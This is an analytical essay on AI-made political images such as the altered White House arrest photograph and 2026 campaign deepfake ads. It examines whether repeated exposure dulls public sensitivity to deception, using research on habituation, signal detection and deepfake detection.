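# Habituation to AI-made political images and the public norm against deception

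## AI-made political images, and when they deceive

Governments, political parties and their supporters now routinely publish images, video and audio made or altered with AI. Some are cartoons, and others could pass for news photographs. One question is whether a particular fake misleads the people who see it. Another is whether seeing such images repeatedly makes people less able to notice deception, less troubled by it, or less willing to punish it. A case from January 2026 raises both questions.

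### The altered arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026 federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, for her part in a protest that disrupted a church service in St Paul. One of the church's pastors is also an official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency whose operations the protesters opposed. The same day the White House posted a photograph of her arrest on its X account. In it she is weeping, her hands behind her back, beside a blurred figure with a badge. A caption in capitals calls her a "far-left agitator" and blames her for "orchestrating church riots". Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, reported that the account of Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong's face was neutral.

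The alteration came to light because a genuine version was already public. In The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, reporters traced both pictures with image search engines. Noem had posted hers about half an hour before the White House posted the tearful version, and they found no earlier copy of the tearful one online. They also checked the White House picture for SynthID, a hidden marker that Google puts in images made with its AI tools. The first check indicated that the picture was made with those tools, but a later one classed it as authentic. Google did not explain the discrepancy, and The Intercept amended its article and headline on 24 January. According to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, the White House picture carried no watermark or label, and viewers could see the change only by comparing it with the Homeland Security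 version.

The next day Levy Armstrong released a video that her husband had shot. It runs for more than seven minutes and covers the handcuffing and the walk to a government vehicle, and she does not appear to cry at any point. An agent filming her on a phone tells her that the footage will not go on Twitter. "We don't want to create a false narrative," the agent says. If Noem's account had not posted first and the husband had not been filming, the evidence against the picture would have been statements from Levy Armstrong and her lawyer and a watermark detector that gave contradictory results.

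Officials neither defended the picture as accurate nor apologised for it. Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, wrote on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." A spokesperson told NOTUS in an email that the account often posts memes to get its message across. In the same email, the spokesperson assured NOTUS that pictures of ICE detainees, which President Trump had shown to reporters that Monday, were unaltered. The press office was thus asking the public to take one realistic picture as a joke and others as a record, though nothing in the pictures marked the difference.

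Lawyers who spoke to The Intercept disagreed about how much the post mattered. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence attorney, thought it might prejudice her case because she looks weak and scared in it, which some people would read as guilt. Ron Kuby, a veteran civil rights lawyer, expected no meaningful sanction from a judge. "This is just Thursday in America," he said. He was outraged by the federal prosecution, not the graphic. Someone dulled by repeated fakes might talk like that, but so might someone who was still just as angry, but at what he saw as the larger wrong. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and nearly all the evidence on whether the public has stopped caring has the same problem.

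### Synthetic media, deepfakes and soft fakes

Synthetic media are images, video or audio made or materially altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A soft fake is synthetic media whose artificial origin is obvious or admitted, used to flatter, mock or illustrate. The tearful photograph is a deepfake, although it began as a genuine picture. A video President Trump posted in October 2025, in which he flies a fighter jet over protesters, is a soft fake. Some material fits neither term. For example, a photorealistic portrait of an invented citizen smiling beside a party slogan may fool people into thinking the citizen is real, but it doesn't depict a real person.

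Researchers draw these lines in different places, so their counts differ. *A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) covers only images generated entirely by AI, with no photographic source, so it would not count the Levy Armstrong picture. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) uses "deepfake" for any AI-made image, including artwork and doctored logos. The sections below refer to what it measured as the prevalence of synthetic images.

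### How common such images have become

Livernoche and colleagues collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around Canada's federal election. They ran the images through a detector trained on more than five million real and synthetic pictures, which flagged 5.9% of them as synthetic (7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky). On a hand-checked sample from the same platforms, the detector correctly identified 99.2% of real images but caught only 77.9% of the synthetic ones. Those error rates imply a true share of about 6.6%.

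Synthetic images made up 9.2% of the images posted by right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those posted by left-leaning accounts. Part of that gap is because more than half of the left-leaning posts in the sample were on Bluesky, where few people of any political leaning shared synthetic images. On X alone, the gap was narrower, at 9.7% against 6.5%.

Few people saw most of this material. Synthetic images drew 0.5% of all views on X, and the politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. Nearly half were benign or unrelated to politics, and the accounts that posted the most had small followings. Realistic fabrications that mimic news photographs were rare, but they drew more views than most other political types, including attacks and hate images. These fabrications matter most to anyone worried about deception, and the low average for synthetic images as a whole obscures their reach.

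Parties behave differently from most users. Geise and colleagues examined 1,868 images that German parties and their youth organisations posted on Instagram in the six weeks before the federal election of February 2025. They classed 68 as AI-generated, under 4%. None was labelled, and 73.5% were photographic in style. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) posted 39 of them, about half of all the images it posted. The youth wing of the Social Democrats posted 13, the Bavarian conservatives of the CSU eight, and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance three. More than a third of the 68 were portraits of "ordinary citizens", alone or in groups, who did not exist. The coders worked by eye, looking for odd hands, lighting and skin, and would have missed any fake without visible flaws.

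Anstead and Cammaerts (2025), in *Seeing is believing?*, gathered 402 pieces of visual misinformation during elections in Belgium, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, using dummy accounts that followed prominent figures on the left or the right. AI-made items were a majority only in the American sample. Elsewhere people more often misled in older ways, by cropping, editing or mislabelling real pictures. In the British sample 52.2% of the items were broadly satirical, including a video of Nigel Farage playing Minecraft. Because feeds built this way over-represent partisans, they show what partisans share with one another but reveal little about what a typical voter saw. Hurt and Skeet (2025), in *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies*, report deepfake incidents around elections in at least 38 countries.

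In the United States, the growth is clearest in advertising budgets. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) lists 164 political ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI by early September 2026, at a cost of just under $80 million, up from 33 ads and about $20 million in its May count. By 11 October, the project had counted 220 ads costing more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 for the whole 2024 campaign (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). After the election, the journalism institute Poynter put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 sum (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

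Republicans account for most AI-made political ads. By October they had sponsored 81% of the ads and accounted for 88% of the spending, and Poynter's final figure for Republican-affiliated groups is 90% of the ads. Pro-Democratic sponsors had 11% of the ads in September. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, attributes the imbalance to the Republican Party's more favorable view of the technology. In the 2025 New York mayoral race, the campaign of former Democratic governor Andrew Cuomo released, and then deleted, an AI-made video of invented "criminals" endorsing his rival Zohran Mamdani.

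These totals are poor guides to the amount of deception. The Wesleyan researchers find ads through disclaimers, press reports and their coders' suspicions, and they describe the result as an undercount. But they also include any ad partly made with AI, even if AI supplied only a stock shot of a handshake. Disclosure is a slightly better guide, and more than 70% of the videos in the October count had no notice that AI was involved. According to Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, four states prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more require some form of disclosure. No federal statute deals specifically with the subject.

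PolitiFact describes a November 2025 study in which political actors held back from using generative AI because they feared how the press and the public would react, and it sees signs that this fear is fading. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, attributes the change to the administration's everyday use of AI imagery, which she calls "a really normalizing force". Cost could also explain the growing use, since Republicans say that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than conventional ones. The growth alone therefore does not show that public tolerance has changed.

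The ads did not obviously win votes. Jefferson Public Radio's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) concludes that they did not sway voters, and James Talarico, a Texas Democrat who was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race. His win does not settle the matter, because nobody knows what his margin would have been without the ads. The worry about habituation does not depend on whether the ads win votes, because voters could, for unrelated reasons, reject every candidate who used a deepfake and still be growing used to deepfakes.

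### What counts as deception

To deceive people is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief. A false political image that nobody believes does not deceive anyone, though it may be an attempt to. A viewer who accidentally mistakes an old parody for news holds a false belief, but nobody has deceived them. Deception also does not require a false statement. A genuine photograph with a misleading caption can deceive, so the cropped and mislabelled pictures in Anstead and Cammaerts's sample are part of the same problem.

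One image can prompt several beliefs, so it helps to ask which one is at stake. A viewer of the Levy Armstrong picture might come to believe that a camera recorded the scene, that she wept when the agents took her away, and that she is the sort of person who breaks down when the law catches up with her. These beliefs can be true or false independently, and in much of the argument over AI imagery the two sides are talking about different ones.

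A satirist, unlike a deceiver, wants the audience to recognize that what they are seeing is false, so satire fails with anyone who believes it. Exaggeration works in a similar way. The campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, released an AI-made ad in which the Tooth Fairy cannot afford to pay children under Governor Kathy Hochul. Viewers were meant to recognize the fairy as made up and take the complaint about the cost of living seriously. They may think the complaint is unfair, but no one has tricked them into believing that an event happened.

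Indifference to truth is harder to classify. A person may publish a picture caring only that it spreads, not whether viewers end up with true or false beliefs. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of speech "bullshit" and distinguished it from lying, because a liar pays attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it. Strictly, an indifferent person does not aim to create a false belief, but foreseeing that many people will form one and publishing anyway is close enough to deception that the people misled have little reason to care about the difference. Most people would apply the public norm against deception to this conduct too. Below, "deception" keeps its strict sense and indifference is named separately, because people may react differently to the two.

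### Four hard cases

In the autumn of 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted an AI-made video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, grinning as he says of the government shutdown, "Every day gets better for us." Hurt and Skeet point out that the quotation is accurate but the footage is fabricated. Viewers who believe Schumer said those words are right, but they are wrong if they believe a camera caught him grinning as he said them. The grin is evidence about his attitude, and it turns a remark about political advantage into pleasure at a crisis. If the quotation had been damaging enough alone, the committee could have printed it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute made the same point about a later ad, in which the campaign of Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, used an AI-made Talarico to deliver Talarico's own controversial remarks. She said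 Paxton would have been better served by presenting the quotes on their own.

AI-made political videos vary in how much they invent, and the Schumer video is at the low end. Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, found that Paxton's ad drew on things Talarico had really said but altered some of the wording and cut context. A deepfake from Representative Mike Collins's campaign went further, showing Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia saying of farms, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram," which he never said. The more content a campaign invents, the more false beliefs a trusting viewer takes away, so the Schumer video differs from the Ossoff one only in degree. If its makers expected viewers to take the footage for a recording, the Schumer video deceives them about his demeanour.

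The fighter-jet video shows Trump dropping what appears to be excrement on the Americans who had marched in the "No Kings" protests of 18 October 2025. It is cartoonish, and nobody is likely to think it happened. The ads for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, were also cartoonish, and Walker describes them as closer to memes than to deepfakes. None of this is deception under the definition. Hurt and Skeet object strongly to the jet video, but they object to its cruelty and to a president's contempt for citizens who were exercising their rights. When they write that the public is "being desensitized", they name ridicule and racist images. They offer no measurement, and even if they are right, people inured to mockery may be no more tolerant of being fooled.

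**A labelled attack ad.** A political action committee named Front Line Action ran an ad against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan. It contains a fabricated family photograph of him with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs, and a scene in which he plays a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Written and spoken notices disclose the use of AI. A viewer who understands them will not believe that a camera recorded these scenes, so whether the ad deceives that viewer depends on what it leads them to believe about El-Sayed. The group told reporters that the content was grounded in his public statements and in documented reporting about his associates. If that were so, the ad would be a harsh illustration of a true claim. If the cards attribute to him views he does not hold, Hurt and Skeet's general complaint that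 a disclaimer on a lie only documents it applies, because the label does not correct the false claim about his views.

AI labels can also become part of the attack. An ad for Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, shows an AI-made Governor Josh Shapiro delivering a speech he never gave. The fake Shapiro accurately discloses that AI created the ad, "thanks to big, beautiful data centers", and then confesses to fast-tracking such centres after taking $5 million in contributions.

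**An unlabelled, realistic edit by a government.** The Levy Armstrong picture meets the definition more fully than the other three. The belief that she wept is false, the picture is realistic, the account was official, and the caption reads like an ordinary government arrest announcement. Only the intention is in dispute. In the officials' favour, a department of the same government had already published the true version, which counts against a deliberate fraud. Against them, a joke needs some sign by which people can recognise it, and this picture had none. To accept the innocent account, a reader would have to suppose that the staff expected everyone to notice an edit that could be seen only by comparing the picture with another post.

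### "Only a meme"

The Republican communications consultant Zach Henry gave a longer version of Dorr's answer in Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026). Memes carry layered messages that are clear to people who know the form and obscure to outsiders. People who spend their lives online, Henry said, will see the altered picture "and instantly recognize it as a meme". Campaign operatives say in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that most voters can now tell what is real from what is not. On this view, nobody who matters is misled, and people who complain have failed to recognise the genre. Blakeman similarly defended one of his campaign's AI ads as satire when New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate it for missing labels.

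Henry went on to say that your grandparents may not understand the meme, but will ask their children or grandchildren about it because it looks real. His defence therefore concedes that some viewers will take the picture at face value, which its makers can know beforehand. Those who do not ask will go on believing that Levy Armstrong wept. Towards these viewers, the makers are at best indifferent to the truth. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, thought the word "meme" was used to cast the picture as a joke like the earlier cartoons and so, presumably, to shield the White House from criticism. He judged the picture's purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons.

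Critics' other reply is that such images work because they feel true, even when they fool no one. A supporter who knows that the tears are artificial may still find the picture apt, and may come away more convinced that the protesters were frauds who crumbled. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, said that altered images from credible sources crystallise "an idea of what's happening, instead of showing what is actually happening". The epistemologist Cailin O'Connor told Walker that negative feelings about a public figure can persist in viewers who recognise that the footage is synthetic. Anstead and Cammaerts reached a similar conclusion from their British material. Probably nobody mistook a picture of Prime Minister Keir Starmer in a rainbow hijab for a photograph, but it expressed a view about politics, race and sexuality, and it helped people who shared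 that view find each other.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that a recognised fake does no harm, but it is weaker as a charge of deception. If an image influences people who know it is fake, it does so by some means other than a false belief about what happened. Newspaper caricatures do the same, and caricature is an old and respectable part of political life. To support the charge of deception, a critic has to show that the image leaves viewers with a false belief about the person or the situation, for example that Levy Armstrong was ashamed, when her lawyer says she was calm and dignified. Sometimes a critic can show this. In other cases the image only strengthens a feeling viewers already had, and the right complaint is that it is unfair, or beneath the office that published it.

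The distinction matters for any study of public reaction. The fighter jet may never have been deceptive, so people's indifference to it would not show how they will respond to a forged record.

### The worry in five steps

Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, put the general worry briefly to Walker. The more artificial media people consume, he said, the less able they will be to tell true from false, "and also the less that they might care". To get from there to a harm to democracy takes several steps, each of which could be mistaken:

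1. Exposure to AI-made political images is routine.
2. Repetition dulls a person's response to them.
3. The dulling spreads from the images a person has seen to deception in general.
4. People whose responses have dulled weaken the shared norm against deceiving the public.
5. A weaker norm weakens democratic oversight.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, all five would hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). So a person can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

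The evidence that exposure is routine is strong for American campaign advertising in 2026 and much weaker elsewhere. In Canada a year and a half earlier, synthetic images accounted for one in two hundred views on X. Money and image counts are also indirect measures of exposure, since they do not show how many such pictures a given voter saw or whether that voter recognised them.

People can grow used to deception only if they recognize it, which is a difficulty for the idea of dulling. A viewer who takes a deepfake for a real recording doesn't know they have been deceived. Someone who laughs at a soft fake has noticed the artifice, but nobody was deceiving them. People get practice in meeting deception only from images made to deceive that they then recognize as fake, either on their own or because someone tells them, as with the Levy Armstrong picture. These are probably a small share of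 AI-made political images. The worry is therefore serious only if people carry over to real deceptions the ease they have acquired with harmless fakes, so it depends heavily on the third step.

The fourth step moves from individuals to a group. A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think it should be followed. Someone can be privately unmoved by a forged photograph but still expect colleagues, editors and voters to be angry, and will behave accordingly. Private habituation therefore damages the norm only when it becomes visible, for instance when people stop criticising forgeries. A norm can also weaken while everyone is still privately angry. Ramesh Srinivasan of the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that when the White House shares AI-made content, it grants permission to others in positions of power to share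 unlabelled synthetic material. Such permission can weaken the norm without any habituation. Evidence against the second step would therefore weaken this argument, but it would not show that the norm is safe.

Oversight depends on the norm because much of the penalty for deceiving the public comes from other people's reactions and, in the United States at least, little comes from law. Kuby expected nothing from the judge in Levy Armstrong's case. The operatives who spoke to Axios in April 2026 did expect voters to react, and warned that campaigns manipulating reality to mislead would risk a backlash and might seem dishonest. Fear of that reaction restrains people before they act. If that fear faded, a campaign or press office that wished to deceive would have one less reason to hold back, and the reporters, courts and legislators who rely on official pictures as a record would have to check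 each one.

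## What habituation is, and what losing sensitivity to deception would mean

The claim that repetition dulls people's response to AI-made images borrows the term "habituation" from experimental psychology, where researchers have described the effect since 1887. Habituation is the weakening of a person's or animal's response to a repeated stimulus, when tired senses or muscles are not the cause. Catharine Rankin and colleagues included that exclusion in their 2009 definition, which appears in the review *Habituation to pain*.

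In the standard example of habituation, from the encyclopedia entry *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, a cat turns its head towards a ringing bell. As the ringing goes on, the cat turns less often and less far. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn its head again. Recordings from the first relay of its auditory system show as much electrical activity as before, so its hearing has not dulled. Another stimulus can still make it turn its head just as far, so its muscles are not tired.

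### The criteria

Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine features of habituation in 1966, and Rankin's group later expanded the list to ten. *Characteristics of Habituation*, a Florida State University course handout, summarizes the older list, and *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, a paper on rewards by Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), summarizes the newer one.

The response falls with repetition, usually fastest at first, and levels off along a negative exponential curve. Suppose a first fake provokes indignation of 100 on some scale, the floor is 20, and each further fake removes half of whatever remains above the floor. Indignation then runs 100, 60, 40, 30, 25, and the first drop is bigger than the next three together. In *Novelty detection and orienting*, people's skin conductance, which rises when alertness makes them sweat slightly, fell in nearly this way over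 six repetitions. Pollsters who began asking about AI images only in 2026, after voters had seen hundreds of them, might therefore find a flat line and miss the earlier fall.

If the stimulus stops for a while, the response at least partly recovers. The fact that it recovers does not establish how long the pause must be for political images.

Habituation is also specific to the stimulus. An animal that ignores one sound will still respond to a different one, but the closer the new sound is to the old, the weaker the response. *Habituation as optimal filtering* models stimuli as points in a space, with the carry-over between them shrinking exponentially with distance. This specificity matters to whether ease with harmless fakes spreads to real deception. The work on bells and lights does not show how similar viewers find a cartoon like the fighter-jet video and a forgery like the altered arrest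 photograph.

Dishabituation is the return of the old response after something new interrupts. It is easy to confuse with specificity. The cat's interest in the mouse shows specificity, and its renewed interest in the bell afterwards shows dishabituation. The political equivalent would be a shocking forgery that made people angry again about the routine fakes they had stopped noticing. Dishabituation weakens with repetition, so a fifth shocking forgery should revive less anger than the first.

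People habituate faster to frequent stimuli than to rare ones, and faster to mild stimuli than to strong ones. Responses to a very intense stimulus may not visibly decline at all. People will therefore probably habituate more to mild cartoons they see every day than to a forged photograph of a real woman's arrest. Repetition can also strengthen a response, which psychologists call sensitisation. A dripping tap that is tolerable at first can become maddening after a few hours, and some voters may come to feel that way about fakes.

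A decline in a survey measure satisfies only one of these criteria. Lloyd and colleagues describe the same difficulty in rats. A thirsty rat that works for water slows down over a session, and the obvious explanation is that it is no longer thirsty. To distinguish this from habituation, researchers can change the reward slightly or introduce an unrelated novelty and see whether the rat speeds up again. Lloyd's group also found that rats slowed down when their only reward was a light coming on, which cannot quench thirst.

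### Other reasons a response can fade

Fatigue is the simplest alternative to habituation as an explanation for a weaker response. A concert-goer who stops clapping because her hands hurt will be able to clap again after ten minutes' rest, but a more exciting performer won't make her hands hurt less. A fact-checker who misses fakes at the end of a long shift is tired in the same way.

Learning is harder to separate from habituation, because psychologists disagree about whether habituation is itself a kind of learning. The Texas Wesleyan University textbook chapter *Unlearned Adaptive Behaviors* mentions the terms "proto-learning" and "quasi-learning" for habituation, and gives the example of someone who jumps at a stranger's first sneeze and barely reacts to the sixth. Learning in the fuller sense adds a skill or a connection. A bank cashier who handles forged notes and is told each time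 which ones were forged gets quicker at spotting them. If voters learned from fakes in this way, they might well look calmer because they were better at dealing with them.

Unlike habituation, reasoned updating doesn't require repeated exposure. A tenant whose landlord has told her he will test the fire alarm at noon stays in her chair when it rings. One reliable message changed her response, and the smell of smoke would change it back. A voter who learns that a government account posts jokes, and stops reading its pictures as news, is responding just as sensibly.

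People who are resigned to something stop objecting to it but still mind it. A commuter whose train is late every morning gives up complaining because it has never helped, but he is as annoyed as he was in the first week. He would complain again if the company started responding.

Researchers who count only complaints, shares or votes cannot tell people who still mind but have given up objecting from people who no longer mind. They also have to measure how people feel, then test whether the response returns after a break, a novel stimulus, new information or a better chance of being heard. Most public arguments about numbness to AI images offer far less evidence than this.

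### Three meanings of "less sensitive"

"Less sensitive to deception" can mean that people are worse at telling fake from real, less upset by fakes, or more lenient in judging the people who make them.

A person can lose the ability to detect deception, the emotional reaction to it, or the willingness to condemn it without losing the others. A forensic analyst who examines forged videos all day may be very good at detecting them and feel nothing. A man who believes every picture in his feed may be furious when his daughter tells him that one was fake. A party loyalist may spot a forgery, dislike it, and excuse it by saying the other side started it. Nate Persily warns of both worse detection and less concern, and either could happen without the other.

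Because people react only to the fakes they notice, a fall in detection would reduce public anger even if people were as quick to anger as before. Experimenters who want to study anger or leniency therefore have to tell people that the picture is fake. Detection is easier to study because researchers can mark answers right or wrong, but the share of right answers is a poor measure of it.

### Signal detection

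Signal detection theory distinguishes between a viewer's skill at telling real and fake images apart and their tendency to give one answer more than the other. A viewer who gives the same answer for every image has no skill, even though calling everything fake catches every fake and calling everything real never mislabels a real photograph.

Treat "fake" as the signal. Let H be the share of fakes that a viewer calls fake, and F the share of real images that the viewer calls fake. The theory assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. For real images these impressions scatter in a bell curve around one average, and for fakes they scatter in a curve of the same width around a higher average. The viewer says "fake" whenever the impression passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is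 the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. If the cut-off lies k above the average for real images, then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives the formula for d', and measuring the cut-off from the midpoint, d'/2, gives the formula for c.

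| Viewer | Fakes called fake (H) | Real images called fake (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Trusting | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | +0.58 |
| Suspicious | 92% | 40% | 1.66 | −0.58 |

The trusting viewer misses 40% of fakes, twice as many as the balanced viewer, because he needs more evidence before he calls an image fake. He still tells fake from real almost exactly as well, so his miss rate alone is a misleading measure of his ability to spot fakes. The suspicious viewer needs less evidence, and so rejects 40% of real images.

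Which viewer does best depends on how common fakes are. In a feed of 1,000 images, 60 of them synthetic (close to the share in the Canadian election sample), the balanced viewer would miss 12 fakes and wrongly doubt 188 real images. The trusting viewer would miss 24 and doubt 75, and the suspicious viewer would miss about 5 and doubt 376. The trusting viewer makes the fewest mistakes here, but someone who thinks missing a fake is much worse than doubting a real image could reasonably choose to be more suspicious.

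Repeated exposure could change either d' or c. It might lower d' if people stopped looking closely. It might raise c if AI imagery came to look too ordinary to arouse suspicion, or lower c if people came to doubt everything. None of these is a change in how much people mind deception, since c measures only a person's readiness to say "fake".

### Judging the same deepfakes twice

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, tested how well people detect deepfakes they have already seen. They recruited 110 English-speaking adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person watched 40 videos, half of them real and half with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both, and judged whether each was real or fake. The site showed the correct answer after each judgment. The participants then judged the same 40 videos in a new order.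 Afterwards they repeated the whole procedure with 40 videos from a different collection.

| | FakeAVCeleb, round 1 | FakeAVCeleb, round 2 | DFDC, round 1 | DFDC, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.3% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| Fakes called real | 49.0% | 38.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% |
| Real videos called fake | 24.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 25.1% |
| d' (approximate) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
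| c (approximate) | +0.33 | +0.19 | +0.34 | +0.19 |

The two collections are FakeAVCeleb and DFDC, the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset. Nearly all the improvement came from catching more fakes, while how often people doubted real videos hardly changed. Hashmi and colleagues did not calculate d' or c, and they leave open whether participants became more discerning or just more willing to answer "fake". The last two rows apply the formulas above to the average error rates, and the results suggest some of both. These estimates are rough because averaging over people with different cut-offs tends to make d' look smaller than it is.

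The shift in c can be explained as a reasonable response to the experiment. People started with a mild lean towards "real", which serves them well outside a laboratory. In Round 1 they learned that half the videos they saw were fake, so they had good reason to require less evidence before calling a video fake.

The feedback helped surprisingly little. The site had given the correct answer for every video, so someone who remembered them all would have scored 100% in round 2. Participants changed their answers on 27.6% of the FakeAVCeleb videos and 32.9% of the DFDC ones. They corrected 44% and 51% of their earlier mistakes, respectively, but also abandoned 18% and 20% of their correct answers. Hashmi and colleagues suggest second-guessing and muddled memory as possible causes, though they measured neither.

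Participants also thought they were better at the task than they were. They rated their confidence at 77.6% on FakeAVCeleb but averaged 65.6% correct over the two rounds. On DFDC, the figures were 76.7% and 63.8%, and the more confident participants were no more accurate than the rest. Each person rated their confidence only once per collection, at the end, so the study did not measure whether confidence grew with exposure.

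The experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of correction, as the paper acknowledges, because everyone received both together on identical videos. A better score in round 2 may therefore reflect practice, familiarity or memory of the labels. A voter scrolling past the same deepfake for the third time usually gets no correction, so her detection could be getting worse even if that of the paid participants improved, and the data would not show it. The participants also knew that their task was to look for fakes, unlike people reading the news. The data were collected in 2020 and 2021, before the generators that campaigns now use were available.

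A clean test would give feedback to only some people, repeat the same videos for some and show new ones to others, and finish by testing everyone on deepfakes they had not seen. Hashmi and colleagues call for a similar design. Until someone runs it, their results are decent evidence that correction helps people a little with particular videos, but almost no evidence about what exposure without correction does.

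### Reactions to synthetic video

Viewers can respond to artificiality even when their task is something else. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with American adults in 2023, with preregistered hypotheses and analysis plans. Each participant watched one version of an educational video about viruses. In the first two experiments, some people saw a ghostly duplicate laid over the picture, heard an echo on the voice, or heard the sound a second late. In the third, which analysed 365 people, some saw a deepfaked presenter, heard a synthetic narration, or both. Everyone then rated how accurate, authentic and believable the video was, and how easy it was to take in.

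Visual distortion and the flaws that deepfake software leaves behind both lowered the credibility ratings. The deepfakes also made the presenter seem less vivid, but people learned about as much from them. Wegmann and colleagues had expected the flaws to work by reducing processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. But the deepfakes left fluency unchanged, so viewers' doubts must have had some other source.

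Nobody in these experiments saw a synthetic video repeatedly, and a neutral lesson from an unknown presenter is very different from an attack ad. But the result suggests an explanation other than habituation for any future decline in viewers' reactions. If viewers rate a video lower because of its flaws, their doubts will shrink as the software improves, even if they stay just as alert. If Americans reacted less to political deepfakes in 2026 than in 2023, researchers would have to rule out better fakes as the cause before concluding that viewers had become less sensitive. Researchers could keep the quality constant by showing the same old video to people who have seen many deepfakes and to people who have seen few, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

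### Getting used to one's own lies

The most direct laboratory evidence on emotional sensitivity to deception concerns people who deceive others. In *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) asked 80 adults to advise a partner, actually an actor, on how much money was in a glass jar of pennies. In some blocks of trials, participants earned more if the partner guessed too high, and they believed the partner did not know this. The researchers never told anyone to lie. They measured each lie by comparing these blocks with blocks in which honesty earned participants the most.

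Participants' lies grew over 60 trials, but only when they stood to gain. When only their partner could gain, they lied at a steady rate. They lied most when both sides profited, overstating by nearly £13 on average, compared with about £7 when they gained at their partner's expense.

Twenty-five participants did the task in a brain scanner. Garrett and colleagues looked at regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala. Its response to a lie of a given size weakened as the lies accumulated, and the larger the drop from one lie to the next, the more the following lie grew. To rule out the possibility that people were merely getting used to the money, the researchers varied the reward from trial to trial, paid out on one trial chosen at random, and gave no results along the way. They interpret this to mean that unease normally restrains a liar and that repetition reduces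 that unease.

Twenty-five people is a small sample for a claim of that kind, and the neuroscientist Tom Johnstone, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that the results needed replication in a larger one. Later researchers have mostly studied the behaviour, with mixed results. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, where participants earned money on every correct trial, lying tended, if anything, to decline over time. Daniel Effron and colleagues had found in 2015 that lying did not increase over 20 rounds until the last one, when people knew it was their final chance.

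Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, traced the disagreement to the method of payment. They had 76 students roll dice in private for 20 rounds and report the results for money. When the researchers paid for one random round, as Garrett's group had, lying increased throughout. When they paid the total, it rose and then fell. The experiment therefore reproduced the steady escalation, but only under the original payment method. It is not obvious why a fading emotion would depend on how the payment is calculated, so the students' calculations about money must explain some of the pattern.

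Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, found a more abrupt change. In their pilot, 36 students judged which side of a box held more dots, and earned ten times as much for answering "right" as for answering "left", whichever was correct. Nineteen ended up answering "right" every time. After they switched, their time per trial fell from about 0.7 seconds to 0.4. Reeck and Ariely (Ariely also co-wrote the 2016 study) think these students had stopped deliberating. This might be habituation, but someone who had decided to take the money would also answer quickly.

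Research on dishonesty also has a poor record in general. In *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, Bartoš analysed 286 test results from 99 articles, estimated that few would replicate, and found signs that many unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. This is a reason to be less confident in the amygdala finding, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

Even a solid finding about liars would apply poorly to people who see AI-made images. A liar always knows that the statement is false, but a viewer often does not. The liar's unease is about his own conduct and discourages him from pursuing a reward, whereas a viewer gives up nothing by staying indignant at someone else's conduct. The liar also chooses how large his next lie will be, so a fading response can lead him to escalate, but a viewer doesn't control what the next post contains.

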